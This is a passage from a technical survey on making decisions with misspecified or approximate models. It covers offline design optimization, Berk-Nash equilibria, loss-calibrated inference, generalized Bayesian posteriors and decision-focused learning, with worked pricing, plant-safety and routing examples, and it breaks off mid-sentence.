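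Other methods change the predictor as the search moves. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2020) refits the predictor, which it calls an oracle, at each step of the search. It weights each training example by its density ratio, so that examples resembling the current candidates count for more. If the model class contained the truth, the same parameter would be best everywhere, and reweighting would only waste data. When the class is misspecified, reweighting changes which member is KL-closest and favours one that is accurate in the region being searched.

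The cost is a smaller usable sample. Fannjiang and Listgarten measure it by the effective sample size,

n_e = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the weight of example i. In the deep-discount example, 10,000 sales records would contain about 10 with a weight of 1,000 and the rest with a weight of zero, so the effective sample size would be 10. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest skipping the refit when this number gets too small. In their main experiment they instead raised every weight to the power 0.2, which turns a weight of 1,000 into about 4.

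That experiment searched for superconductors that work at high temperatures. A model fitted to 21,263 known materials served as the truth, and training data were generated to resemble the bottom 80%. The experiment compared six search methods with and without reweighting. One method, conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS), repeatedly samples designs and shifts toward those with high predictions, while staying near the training distribution. Reweighting raised the median true temperature of CbAS's top-rated designs from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin, and the share that beat the best training example from 0.11% to 3.78%. Without reweighting, the correlation between predicted and true temperatures among the top-rated designs was only 0.05, so the predictor was almost useless for choosing between them. Reweighting raised the correlation to 0.56.

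Better designs did not always come with better predictions. With reward-weighted regression, reweighting raised the median true temperature from 43.4 to 71.4 kelvin, but the typical prediction error on the top-rated designs also grew, from 7.4 to 12.7 kelvin. Without reweighting, the search had stayed where the predictor was accurate and found few good designs there. CMA-ES, a search method that does not limit distance from the data, reached designs with a typical prediction error of more than 27,000 kelvin. Reweighting reduced that error to 9,500 kelvin, which is still far too large for the predictions to be useful.

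The gains did not carry over well to Design-Bench, where the reweighted version of CbAS scored lower than the ordinary version on six of eight problems, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. One possible reason is that the weights were less accurate. Fannjiang and Listgarten generated designs from a normal distribution, whose density they could compute exactly. The Design-Bench version uses a neural network whose density has no exact formula.

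Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the predictor to rank the high-scoring designs in the data above the others, because optimization depends more on the right order than on the right values. Their upper bound on the ranking error includes the average distance between near-optimal designs and the training data, which they identify as the main source of error. In a two-dimensional test where the predictor was trained on only the worst 60% of designs, ranking errors increased with distance from the data. They also prove a tighter upper bound for ranking than for squared error under certain conditions, but a method with a tighter bound doesn't necessarily make fewer errors, so the experiments are better evidence.

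In the table, a score of 1 usually represents the best design in the full dataset, including the designs withheld from the methods. Lyu and colleagues tested their method on five of the eight problems.

| Problem | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | CbAS | CbAS with reweighting | Ranking method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.927 | 0.910 | 0.988 |
| DNA, length 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.651 | 0.630 | 0.686 |
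| Molecule | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.473 | 0.249 | – |
| Neural network architecture | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.683 | 0.506 | – |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.503 | 0.421 | 0.506 |
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.941 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.959 |
| Hopper robot controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.141 | 0.137 | – |

The ranking method had the best average rank among the recent methods that Lyu and colleagues compared. Its advantage over plain gradient ascent comes mostly from the two robot problems. The scores on the DNA and superconductor problems are close, and because the two papers ran their experiments separately, small differences are weak evidence that one method is better. Qian and colleagues report another method, which learns from artificial search paths through the data and had an average rank of 3.1 among 25 methods on five Design-Bench problems.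 Other remedies include pessimistic scores, which penalize high predictions far from the data, and ensembles of predictors.

Benchmarks of this kind measure the best of 128 attempts, so someone who can build only one bridge or launch only one policy would get a worse result than these scores.

### Refitting on the results of the optimizer's choices

If an organization tries the recommended action, adds the results to its data and refits a misspecified model, it can settle on a poor action that the new data appear to confirm. This can happen because the KL-closest model depends on the distribution of the data, which the organization's actions now determine.

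Esponda and Pouzo (2014) define the resting points of this process in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given their belief, and that belief is the one, among those they consider possible, that is closest in KL divergence to the distribution of data the strategies generate. The definition covers games with several players, but a single seller is enough to show the problem.

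In a made-up example, true weekly demand at price p averages 120 − 10p, and production costs nothing. The best price is 6, which sells an average of 60 units a week for a revenue of 360. The seller knows the random variation around average demand but wrongly believes that raising the price by 1 loses only 5 sales. The seller therefore models average demand as A − 5p, with A unknown, which makes the best price under the model A/10.

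Suppose the seller charges 8 and sells 40 units a week on average. These sales fit A = 80, since 80 − 5·8 = 40. The best price under that model is 80/10 = 8, so the seller has no reason to change it. Weekly revenue is 320, and weekly regret is 40. The fitted model's KL divergence from true demand is zero at this price, so no amount of sales data collected at 8 can reveal the mistake.

Starting at the right price doesn't help either. At a price of 6, the fitted A is 90 and the seller raises the price to 9. Refitting on the sales at each new price moves it to 7.5, 8.25, 7.875, and eventually 8. The price also settles at 8 if the seller keeps all the old records, because sales at prices near 8 eventually make up most of them.

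In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) refit the model on a mixture of data from the current policy and data from a separate exploration distribution. They prove that, under three conditions, this method finds a near-optimal policy even if the true system lies outside the model class. The exploration distribution must cover the cases a good policy would reach, some model in the class must fit the mixture with low error, and the refitting procedure must perform nearly as well, on average, as the best single model in hindsight.

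The pricing example shows why the fit to the mixture matters. Suppose half of the seller's data come from the best price, 6, and half from the price that the model currently recommends. Refitting settles at a price of 8.4, with revenue of about 302, less than before. Exploration covers the best price, but no value of A fits both prices. The fitted model, with A = 84, predicts sales of 54 at a price of 6, where the seller actually sells 60, and sales of 42 at 8.4, where the seller sells 36.

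The mixture is still useful because it makes the mistake visible in the data. A seller who notices the mistake and estimates the effect of price instead of assuming it will get the correct slope from these two prices, and then the best price. Exploration helps here only if someone examines the errors and improves the model.

### Collecting data where the decision is close

Liu argues that when measurements are expensive, the analyst should take them where the remaining uncertainty could change the decision. The usual approach is to measure where the prediction is most uncertain. In the example where the better of two routes switches at x = 1, measurements between 0 and 2 are more useful than measurements spread evenly from 0 to 8. They also improve a misspecified model where its accuracy affects the decision. A straight line fitted to costs near the switching point can be accurate there,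 even if it is badly wrong at x = 7, where the choice is obvious.

The analyst can find these cases with Liu's earlier check, the distance that predicted costs would have to move to change the decision. For decisions with a linear cost, with ĉ the vector of predicted costs, w_j the chosen decision and w_k any alternative, this distance is

min over k ≠ j of ĉ·(w_k − w_j) / ‖w_k − w_j‖.

Suppose the predicted costs of two routes are 10 and 12. The costs differ by 2 and the distance between the two decisions is √2, so the predictions would have to move by 2/√2, or about 1.41, before the second route became better. If the confidence region has a radius of 1, the analyst can stop measuring this case. If the predicted costs are 10 and 11 instead, a move of about 0.71 is enough. That is within the radius, so more measurements could change the choice.

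How much this saves depends on how many cases are close to a change in decision. Liu describes a condition under which the share of cases within t of such a change is at most K·t^κ, for some constants K and κ. When κ is large, few cases are close, and the analyst can settle most decisions with few measurements. Choosing cases this way makes the sample unrepresentative, so the analyst may need to reweight it when fitting the model.

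A second rule compares several plausible models and measures the cases where they disagree about the direction of the cost vector. Direction matters because multiplying all costs by the same positive number never changes the best route. Cost predictions of (10, 12) and (20, 24) therefore lead to the same choice, while (10, 11) and (11, 10) lead to opposite choices even though they are much closer together. Liu reports that Wan and co-authors select cases at random, with probabilities proportional to the disagreement in direction, and stop earlier than with rules that ignore the decision.

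Both rules depend on the models under consideration. The seller who charges 8 would see no close decision to investigate, because every model of the form A − 5p that fits the sales recommends 8. It therefore makes sense to reserve some measurements for cases chosen independently of the model, especially cases that a good alternative action might lead to.

### Checks to run before acting

The analyst can check by estimating the density ratio, which is the optimizer's density divided by the data's. If both distributions are known, the analyst can compute the ratio directly. If the optimizer samples n candidates from the data distribution and takes the best, the ratio is at most n. In most other cases, the analyst can train a classifier to distinguish the optimizer's candidates from the data. With equal numbers of each, if the classifier gives a candidate a probability u of coming from the optimizer,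 the estimated ratio is u/(1 − u). *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) notes that in design problems the analyst can usually generate as many candidates as this estimate needs.

Large ratios matter most and are also the hardest to estimate. If the correct value of u is 0.999, the ratio is 999. A classifier that outputs 0.99 implies a ratio of 99, but this error adds only 0.007 nats to its expected log-loss. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) warns that some losses used to train such classifiers put more weight on small ratios, and develops alternatives that prioritize large ones. A low estimate is reassuring only if the classifier can detect the features on which the predictor makes its mistakes.

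An optimizer that returns a single design from a continuous range has an infinite density ratio at that design. The analyst then has to assume that the predictor's error changes slowly between similar designs, and check how far the design is from the data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures the distance from each proposed wing to its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data and rejects wings beyond a fixed threshold. A threshold that is too strict rules out improvements, and the predictor may be wrong even about designs close to the data. For example, Trabucco and colleagues found that a slight change in the angle of one leg could sharply reduce the performance of the D'Kitty robot.

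**Testing the predictor on unseen high-scoring cases can reveal errors that an average over all held-out data may hide.** The analyst can sort held-out cases by predicted value, take the top 1%, and compare their average prediction with their average outcome. A harder test is to fit the predictor on the lower-scoring 80% of the data and see how well it ranks the remaining 20%. The analyst can also estimate the average error on the optimizer's choices by weighting each held-out error by its density ratio. The effective sample size again shows how far to trust this estimate. In the deep-discount example, 10,000 held-out records have an effective sample size of about 10.

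None of these tests covers candidates whose predictions are higher than any in the held-out data. Standard error bars can also be invalid, because the optimizer chose the candidates using a model fitted to the same data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) constructs confidence sets that remain valid despite this dependence, for any regression model. However, the method requires the density ratio, and the sets can become too wide to be useful when the candidates are far from the data.

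A small trial measures the proposed action directly, so its results don't depend on the density ratio or the structure of the model. The glider-wing project, for example, applies its distance limit and then runs a 60-run external test of the selected wings. The number of tests needed depends on how common good candidates are among those the predictor rates highly. Without reweighting, 0.11% of the top-rated materials in Fannjiang and Listgarten's CbAS experiment beat the best training example, so a laboratory testing those materials at random would need about 2,700 tests for a 95% chance of finding one that did. With reweighting, 3.78% did, and about 78 tests would be enough. If the predictor can barely rank its top-rated candidates against each other, testing a varied selection of them is probably better than testing only the few with the highest predictions.

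A trial should also include an alternative that the model predicts will do slightly worse. The seller who charges 8 would learn nothing from another month at that price. At a price of 7, the model predicts sales of 45 and a fall in revenue from 320 to 315, but the seller would sell 50 units on average and earn 350. If weekly sales vary with a standard deviation of 10 units, the gap of 5 units would reach two standard errors after about 16 weeks at the lower price.

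## Adjusting an approximate posterior to the loss

An analyst who has to approximate the posterior can choose a bad action even with a correct model and data on every case that matters. For a neural network with millions of weights, the approximation q is often a separate normal distribution for each weight. Variational inference fits q by minimizing the divergence KL(q‖p(θ | D)), which does not depend on the decision to be made.

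Morais and Pillow (2022) point out in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* that a new utility function leaves the posterior unchanged but may change which approximation q is best. Loss-calibrated inference is therefore designed to preserve the decision that the exact posterior would lead to, even if that makes q less like the posterior overall.

### An approximation that leaves out the accident

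Suppose a plant is either sound or faulty, and the exact posterior gives a 5% probability that it is faulty. Running a faulty plant causes an accident with a loss of 100, and running a sound one causes no loss. Shutting down causes a loss of 1 in either case. The expected loss from running is 5, so the operator should shut down.

Suppose the approximation can cover only one of the two states, just as a narrow normal distribution can cover only one of two distant peaks. Putting all the probability on "sound" gives a divergence of ln(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats. Putting it all on "faulty" gives ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. Variational inference therefore puts it all on "sound". Under that approximation, running the plant has an expected loss of zero, so the operator keeps it running. Under the exact posterior, the expected loss from running is 4 higher than from shutting down.

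The divergence is small because D(q‖p) averages over q, and a state that q gives no probability adds nothing to the average. The reverse divergence, D(p‖q), would be infinite. Expectation propagation, another standard method, approximately minimizes the reverse divergence and so tends to spread q over all the peaks, but the resulting decision may still be wrong. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues describe a nuclear plant where the posterior over temperature has a large peak in the safe range and a small one near the critical threshold. The normal distribution with the same mean and variance as this posterior puts too little probability above the threshold, so the operator again makes the wrong choice.

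For the decision about the faulty plant, the approximation q only has to put the probability of a fault above 1%. An estimate of 2% or 60% is as good as the correct 5%. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose judging q by the extra expected loss, under the exact posterior, of acting on q. In the example, this extra loss is 4 if q puts the probability below 1% and zero if q puts it above. They optimize a bound instead, because calculating the extra loss requires expected losses under the exact posterior, which the analyst is using q to avoid computing.

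### A bound on expected utility

The bound needs a positive utility u(θ, h) for each action h in each state θ. If the loss L has an upper limit, the analyst can use u = M − L, where M is a constant above that limit. Write G(h) for the expected utility of h under the exact posterior. For any q,

log G(h) = log E_q[p(θ | D)·u(θ, h) / q(θ)] ≥ E_q[log u(θ, h)] − D(q‖p(θ | D)).

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The first term on the right favours high utility, and the second keeps q close to the posterior. The prior and the likelihood determine the right-hand side up to a constant that is the same for every q and h, so the analyst can compare its values without knowing the exact posterior.

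The method alternates between two steps, neither of which can lower the bound:

1. Keep the action h fixed and choose the q that maximizes the bound.
2. Keep q fixed and choose the h that maximizes E_q[log u(θ, h)].

Rearranging the bound shows what the first step aims at:

E_q[log u(θ, h)] − D(q‖p(θ | D)) = log G(h) − D(q‖p̃_h), where p̃_h(θ) = p(θ | D)·u(θ, h) / G(h).

The last divergence is zero only when q equals p̃_h. If q can take any form, the best choice is therefore p̃_h, which is proportional to the posterior times the utility, and the bound equals log G(h).

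This q gives extra weight to states in which the action does well, so it is not a statement of belief. In the plant example with M = 200, running has a utility of 200 if the plant is sound and 100 if it is faulty. The best q for running gives a fault a probability of 0.05·100/(0.95·200 + 0.05·100), or 2.6%, about half the correct 5%. The operator should use the method to choose an action and not report q as the risk.

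### The bound in the plant example

The alternation can settle on the wrong action even when q can take any form. The table shows one round for two values of M.

| M | Action held fixed in step 1 | Fault probability under the new q | Action chosen in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Run | 0% | Run |
| 100 | Shut down | 5% | Shut down |
| 200 | Run | 2.6% | Shut down |
| 200 | Shut down | 5% | Shut down |

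With M = 100, running a faulty plant has a utility of zero. If the operator starts by assuming the plant will run, the new q gives a fault zero probability, so running looks best again. The operator can avoid this by starting from each action in turn and choosing the one with the higher final bound, which is log 99 for shutting down and log 95 for running.

If q can cover only one state, changing M or the starting point does not help. Shutting down has the same utility in both states, so its best q is the one ordinary variational inference chooses, and the bound is log(M − 1) − 0.051. Running with that same q gives log M − 0.051, which is always higher. The same problem arises in any decision between a risky action and one with a fixed cost. If ordinary variational inference leaves out the bad state, maximizing the bound will not make q include it.

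In Morais and Pillow's version of the reactor problem, the exact posterior favoured shutting down, but variational inference, expectation propagation and loss-calibrated variational inference all led to leaving the reactor on. The ideal criterion of Lacoste-Julien and colleagues would have given the right answer, but their practical method optimizes only the bound.

### Extending the method to other models and decisions

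Lacoste-Julien and colleagues also give a simpler version for large M, where log(M − L) is close to log M − L/M. The analyst then minimizes

D(q‖p(θ | D)) + E_q[L(θ, h)]/M,

and step 2 becomes the ordinary choice of the action with the lowest expected loss under q. As M grows, the loss term fades and the method turns into ordinary variational inference.

*Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cobb et al., 2018) derives a version of the bound for neural networks. The method updates q using gradients but still requires a finite list of decisions, such as the categories in a classification problem.

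A retailer choosing an order quantity can't go through every possible order in this way. For such decisions, Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, draw parameter values from q, simulate outcomes from each, and use gradients to improve q and the decisions together. They show that adding a constant to the utility weakens the adjustment, even though it leaves the best decision unchanged. The adjustment is strongest when the lowest possible utility is zero. For losses with no upper limit, such as squared error, they set M to a high percentile of the losses that ordinary variational inference produces. In their tests, anything from the 50th to the 95th percentile worked well.

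Morais and Pillow adapt expectation propagation, which represents the posterior as a product of simple factors, one for each observation, and refits them one at a time. They add a factor for the utility, and the method chooses the action each time it refits this factor. In the reactor problem, their method was the only one of the four that led to a shutdown. Its normal distribution matched the posterior poorly overall, but it covered the high temperatures that mattered for the decision.

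### Correcting decisions after inference

Loss-calibrated inference must be rerun whenever the loss changes. An analyst can avoid this by keeping q fixed and correcting the decisions based on it. In *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) summarize each approximate prediction by 20 quantiles and train a small neural network to turn the quantiles into a decision. They train it to minimize the loss on actual outcomes plus a penalty for moving away from the decision that would be best if q were exact.

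*Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) corrects the predicted probabilities instead. It applies the same kind of bound to the predictions, so that the corrected probabilities stay close to the originals but favour outcomes in which the chosen decision does well. A single network learns the correction from cases without known outcomes. It then makes each decision in one pass, while other methods for Bayesian neural networks average over many sampled networks.

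It is not obvious why the second correction should help. The network has no outcomes to learn from, so it can't detect errors in the predictions. If it could fit any correction exactly, maximizing the bound would lead to the decision with the highest expected utility under the original predictions, which the analyst could have found directly. The gains that Vadera and colleagues measure probably come from something else, such as the smoothing from fitting one network to many cases.

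### How much decisions improved

The table gives results that the papers report as numbers. In the two experiments on simulated classification with normal approximations, a score of 0 means the decisions are as good as those from the exact posterior, and a score of 1 means they are always the opposite of those decisions.

| Method | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating updates (Lacoste-Julien and colleagues) | Simulated classification, moderately unequal error costs | Laplace approximation | Score of 0.0084 instead of 0.0099 |
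| Continuous decisions (Kuśmierczyk and colleagues) | Effects of coaching in eight schools | Variational inference | Loss 1% lower |
| Continuous decisions (Kuśmierczyk and colleagues) | Music listening on Last.fm | Variational inference | Loss 1–4% lower |
| Extra utility factor (Morais and Pillow) | Simulated classification | Expectation propagation | No significant difference |
| Corrected decisions (Kuśmierczyk and colleagues) | Last.fm, over- and underestimates weighted by a chosen ratio | Variational inference | Loss 7–24% lower |
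| Corrected decisions (Kuśmierczyk and colleagues) | Last.fm, squared error | Variational inference | No improvement |
| Corrected probabilities (Vadera and colleagues) | Simulated rare class, costly to miss | Variational inference | Average cost of 0.016 instead of 0.019 |

Adjusting q to the loss produced small gains, and a better general-purpose approximation often produced much larger ones. The Laplace approximation in the first row is a normal distribution centred on the posterior's peak. Expectation propagation scored 0.0011 on the same task without using the loss. When the losses assigned to different errors were most unequal, where calibration should matter most, the alternating method only reduced the score from 0.1891 to 0.1890, while expectation propagation scored 0.0033. With equal losses and test cases from a different range than the training data, the alternating method sometimes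 did worse than the Laplace approximation.

Morais and Pillow repeated this kind of experiment and found the same pattern. Switching from variational inference to expectation propagation cut the score by a factor of about 60 to 1,800, while adjusting either method for the loss made no significant difference. An analyst who can compute a better approximation should probably try that first, especially since Kuśmierczyk and colleagues report that loss-calibrated variational inference took about ten times as long as the ordinary kind on the Last.fm data. Their 1% gain on the eight schools is also weak evidence, because they measured it on the same data they used for fitting.

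Correcting decisions afterwards was most useful when the approximation had failed badly. In one test, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues ran variational inference ten times on a regression with many possible inputs. Seven runs gave good decisions without correction. The other three did not converge and gave very bad decisions, which the correction brought close to the best the model allowed. Without the penalty for leaving the standard decision, the network overfitted the squared-error problem on Last.fm and made the decisions worse.

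The gain in Vadera and colleagues' simulation is smaller than the standard deviation across their ten repetitions, which was about 0.01. Their tests on images are more encouraging. In one, a classifier of rotated photographs could refer difficult cases to a person for a fee. The corrected version had lower average costs than both the uncorrected predictions and a loss-calibrated sampling method, whatever the fee. In another, the task was to label the pixels of street scenes, with lower penalties for mistakenly reporting pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The corrected version identified these classes more accurately than the alternatives, including one based on the method of Cobb et al. When they replaced some of the training labels with random ones, the correction helped most at moderate levels of corruption, and every method did badly at high levels.

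### When the model itself is wrong

Loss-calibrated inference protects against a poor approximation of the posterior, but not against a posterior that is wrong because the model class is misspecified. Suppose 5% of plants in this condition are faulty, but the exact posterior under a misspecified model puts the probability at 0.5%. Under that model, running has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from shutting down. Even a perfect loss-calibrated method would therefore select running, with a regret of 4.

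Using the utility during inference does not correct for misspecification, because the method averages the utility over outcomes drawn from the same misspecified model. A retailer whose model understates high demand would simulate too few shortages for every order quantity and adjust the approximate posterior q to those simulations.

The decision-correcting network of Kuśmierczyk and colleagues is different because it learns from actual outcomes. They show this by fitting a straight-line model to strongly curved data. Without the penalty, the network's decisions followed the data instead of the line, but a strong penalty brought them back to the line. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues prefer the second result because users may want decisions that agree with a model they can interpret. A decision-maker who only wants low regret would prefer the first, as long as there is enough data to prevent overfitting.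 Some of the 7–24% gain on Last.fm may also come from correcting the model, not just the approximation.

### Replacing the likelihood with the loss

An analyst who doesn't trust the likelihood can leave it out. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker proposed a general way to do this in 2016, in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*. The analyst starts with a distribution π(θ) and reduces the weight of each θ according to the loss it would have caused on the data:

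q(θ | x₁, …, x_n) ∝ π(θ)·exp(−η·Σ ℓ(θ; x_i)).

Here ℓ(θ; x_i) is the loss on observation i, and the learning rate η controls how quickly the weights respond to losses. If the loss is −log p_θ(x_i) and η is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With any other loss, the result is a generalized posterior, or Gibbs posterior.

The generalized posterior concentrates on the θ with the lowest expected loss under the true distribution, even if no candidate is true. After n observations, the log ratio of two candidates' weights changes by about ηn times the difference in their expected losses. If the loss for θ is the loss from the decision it leads to, the posterior therefore favours the candidate that leads to the best decision rather than the one closest to the true distribution in KL divergence.

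With ordinary updating, the retailer who fits exponential distributions to uniform demand orders 115 units. If ℓ is instead the cost of the order that each mean implies, at 1 per unsold unit and 9 per unit of unmet demand, the generalized posterior concentrates on the mean that implies the best order, 90 units. The retailer could also drop the exponential distributions and weight order quantities directly.

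The retailer has to know what each order would have cost in every past period, which requires records of unmet demand as well as sales.

The same formula works for other objectives. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used a version of it to train their decision-correcting network. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) applies it to counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input, such as a loan application, would have to change to change a model's output. Results from learning theory can guarantee the average performance of a generalized posterior on new data without assuming a likelihood.

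### Setting the learning rate

In ordinary Bayesian updating, the likelihood determines how much each observation should count, but a decision loss doesn't, because its size depends on arbitrary choices such as the currency. A retailer who switches from dollars to cents multiplies every loss by 100 and, unless η falls by the same factor, gets the same posterior as if each observation had appeared 100 times. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, therefore treat the choice of η as an essential part of the method.

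One approach chooses η so that the width of the posterior matches how much the best-fitting θ would vary between samples. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 sales records and starts with equal weights on all order quantities. Near the best order, the expected cost is 45 + 0.05·(w − 90)², so the posterior for the order w is roughly normal with a variance of 10/(1,000·η). If η is 1, its standard deviation is 0.1 units. But the lowest-cost order varies between samples of 1,000 records with a standard deviation of about 0.95 units, so the posterior is far too narrow. Setting η to 0.011 makes the two standard deviations match. If costs were measured in cents, η would need to be 0.00011.

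With equal starting weights, η doesn't affect which order has the highest weight. η matters when the retailer starts with a strong preference for some orders, or wants to know how uncertain the best order is. Other methods set η to limit the harm to predictions when the model is wrong, so the right η depends on what the analyst wants from the posterior.

### The dispute over whether this is Bayesian

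Bissiri, Holmes and Walker presented their rule as a coherent way to update beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi argue that the result is usually a decision posterior, which is a rule for spreading choices over the available actions, rather than a belief posterior, which gives the probabilities a person should hold after seeing the data. They prove that a generalized posterior is an ordinary Bayesian one only if the loss is the negative log of some likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that doesn't depend on θ.

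One of their examples estimates the spread σ of normally distributed data from the loss Σ y_i²/(2σ²). This looks like a normal log-likelihood, but it lacks the term n·log σ, which penalizes large values of σ. Without that term, a larger σ always has a lower loss, and no likelihood gives the values of σ the same weights as this loss does.

The retailer's loss gives order quantities the same weights as a Bayesian would who believed that the probability density of demand peaks at w and falls off exponentially on both sides, nine times as fast above w as below. The retailer has no reason to believe this model, which allows negative demand, but can still use the weights to choose an order without treating them as probabilities about demand.

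McAlinn and Takanashi then ask why a decision-maker would want to spread weight over several actions, since someone who simply minimizes expected loss would put all the weight on the best one. Their answer is that the generalized posterior minimizes

E_q[loss] + D(q‖π)/η.

Here π is a default rule, and the divergence is a penalty for departing from it. They show that, within a broad family of penalties, only KL divergence treats independent problems independently, but they acknowledge that this argument doesn't apply when the problems interact, for example through a shared budget, a network or a ranking.

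In ordinary Bayesian inference, analysts can measure the evidence for one model over another by the ratio of their total weights before normalization, because each total is the probability that the model gave to the data. For a generalized posterior, the total can change with the definition of the loss even when the posterior stays the same. If the shortage cost of 9 is the profit lost on each unmet sale, the retailer could measure the loss as negative profit instead of the cost of a wrong order. The two losses differ by 9 times demand, which doesn't depend on the order, so the posterior is the same. But with 1,000 records, an average demand of 50 and η at 0.011, the total changes by a factor of about e^5,000. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by their predictions on new data. When the aim is a decision, the retailer can also compare the average cost of the orders based on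 each model.

A generalized posterior is tied to one loss, whereas an exact posterior under a correct model can be reused when the costs change. A generalized posterior computed for a shortage cost of 9 favours an order of 90 and contains little information about the best order at a shortage cost of 99. The retailer would have to compute a new one from the sales records.

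## Training a model on the cost of its decisions

A generalized posterior gives more weight to parameters that would have led to cheaper decisions in the past. Decision-focused learning uses the same idea to choose a single set of parameters, usually for a model that predicts costs from features such as the weather or the day of the week. The analyst starts with past cases that include both the features and the costs that followed. For each case, training goes through four steps:

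1. Predict the costs from the features.
2. Find the decision with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Work out what that decision would have cost, given the actual costs.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce this amount.

### The decision loss

Write c for the actual costs, ĉ for the predicted costs and w*(ĉ) for the decision with the lowest predicted cost. If total cost is a sum of the costs of the chosen items, such as the roads on a route, it can be written as c·w. The decision loss is

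ℓ(ĉ, c) = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

Suppose a driver can take one of two routes. The first always costs 1, and the second costs 0.9. A model that predicts 1.05 for the second route has a squared error of 0.0225, but the driver takes the first route, for a decision loss of 0.1. A model that predicts 0.2 has a squared error of 0.49, more than 20 times as large, but the driver takes the second route and the decision loss is zero.

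The decision loss compares each decision with the best one in hindsight. If the second route costs 0.6 on half of all days and 1.2 on the other half, and nothing predicts which, the best policy is to take it every day. This policy has no regret in the sense used so far, but its average decision loss is 0.1. The difference doesn't affect training, because the cost of the best decision in hindsight, c·w*(c), doesn't depend on the model. Liu notes that the analyst can drop this term when the data contain the full costs. Papers on decision-focused learning usually report normalized regret, which is the total decision loss divided by the total cost of the best decisions in hindsight.

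When total cost is a sum of this kind, the decision depends only on the average cost of each item. A model that predicts these averages correctly therefore leads to the best route on any map. Training on decisions is mainly useful when no model in the class can predict them correctly.

### Why the decision loss is hard to minimize

Most machine-learning models are trained by gradient descent, which changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. This doesn't work with the decision loss. If the predicted cost of the second route falls from 1.05 to 1.04, the driver still takes the first route and the loss is still 0.1. The loss changes only when the prediction falls below 1, where it drops to zero, so its gradient is undefined at 1 and zero everywhere else. The same happens in any problem where the best decision is one of a finite number of options, including all linear programs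 (problems with linear costs and linear constraints).

Elmachtoub and Grigas, who introduced the decision loss, proposed a substitute called SPO+ in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022). Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, write it as

ℓ_SPO+(ĉ, c) = 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c) − (2ĉ − c)·w*(2ĉ − c).

The vector 2ĉ − c equals the true costs plus twice the prediction error. SPO+ is zero if the best decision under the true costs is also best under this vector. Otherwise it is positive, and it is never smaller than the decision loss.

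In the two-route example, a prediction of 1.05 gives 2ĉ − c = (1, 1.2), so the lowest cost under these values is 1 and the SPO+ loss is 2.1 − 0.9 − 1 = 0.2. A prediction of 0.2 gives (1, −0.5), and the loss is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0. Above 0.95, the loss rises by 2 for each unit added to the prediction, so gradient descent can move a prediction of 1.05 below 1 and on down to 0.95, which leaves a small margin for error.

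SPO+ can lead to the wrong decision when costs are very uneven. Suppose the second route costs 0.5 on 80% of days and 4 on the rest, and no feature distinguishes the days. Its average cost is 1.2, so the driver should take the first route. Minimizing squared error gives a prediction of 1.2 and the right choice, while minimizing SPO+ gives 0.75 and wrongly selects the second route. When one route has a fixed cost, minimizing SPO+ leads to choosing whichever route is cheaper on more days, regardless of how much the driver loses on the others. If costs are distributed symmetrically around their average, that route is also cheaper on average.

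### Smoothing the decision

Another approach is to make the decision change gradually with the prediction. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) differentiate through the solver. The solution of a smooth optimization problem satisfies a set of equations, and differentiating these equations shows how the solution moves when a predicted cost changes. The chain rule then gives the effect of each model parameter on the actual cost.

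For a linear problem, the analyst first has to add a penalty that makes the solution smooth. In the two-route example, the penalty could be (λ/2)·‖w‖², where w now contains the share of trips on each route. With λ at 0.1 and a prediction of 1.05, the solver puts 25% of trips on the second route. A small increase in the prediction lowers this share and raises the actual cost at a rate of 0.5 per unit of prediction.

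Perturbation methods leave the solver unchanged and add random noise to the predicted costs. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, a prediction of 1.05 leads to the second route 31% of the time. The average cost over many draws therefore changes smoothly with the prediction. The analyst estimates the gradient from a limited number of draws, each requiring another run of the solver.

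Both methods stop working if the prediction is too far from the point where the decision changes. At a prediction of 2, the penalized solver puts no trips on the second route, and noise of this size almost never changes the decision. More smoothing would help, but Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Decision-Focused Learning* that it also moves the smoothed decision further from the one the decision-maker will take.

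### Projecting the prediction error

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, show that the gradient of a smoothed problem has a simple relationship with the prediction error. The gradient of half the squared error is the error itself, ĉ − c. The gradient of regret is

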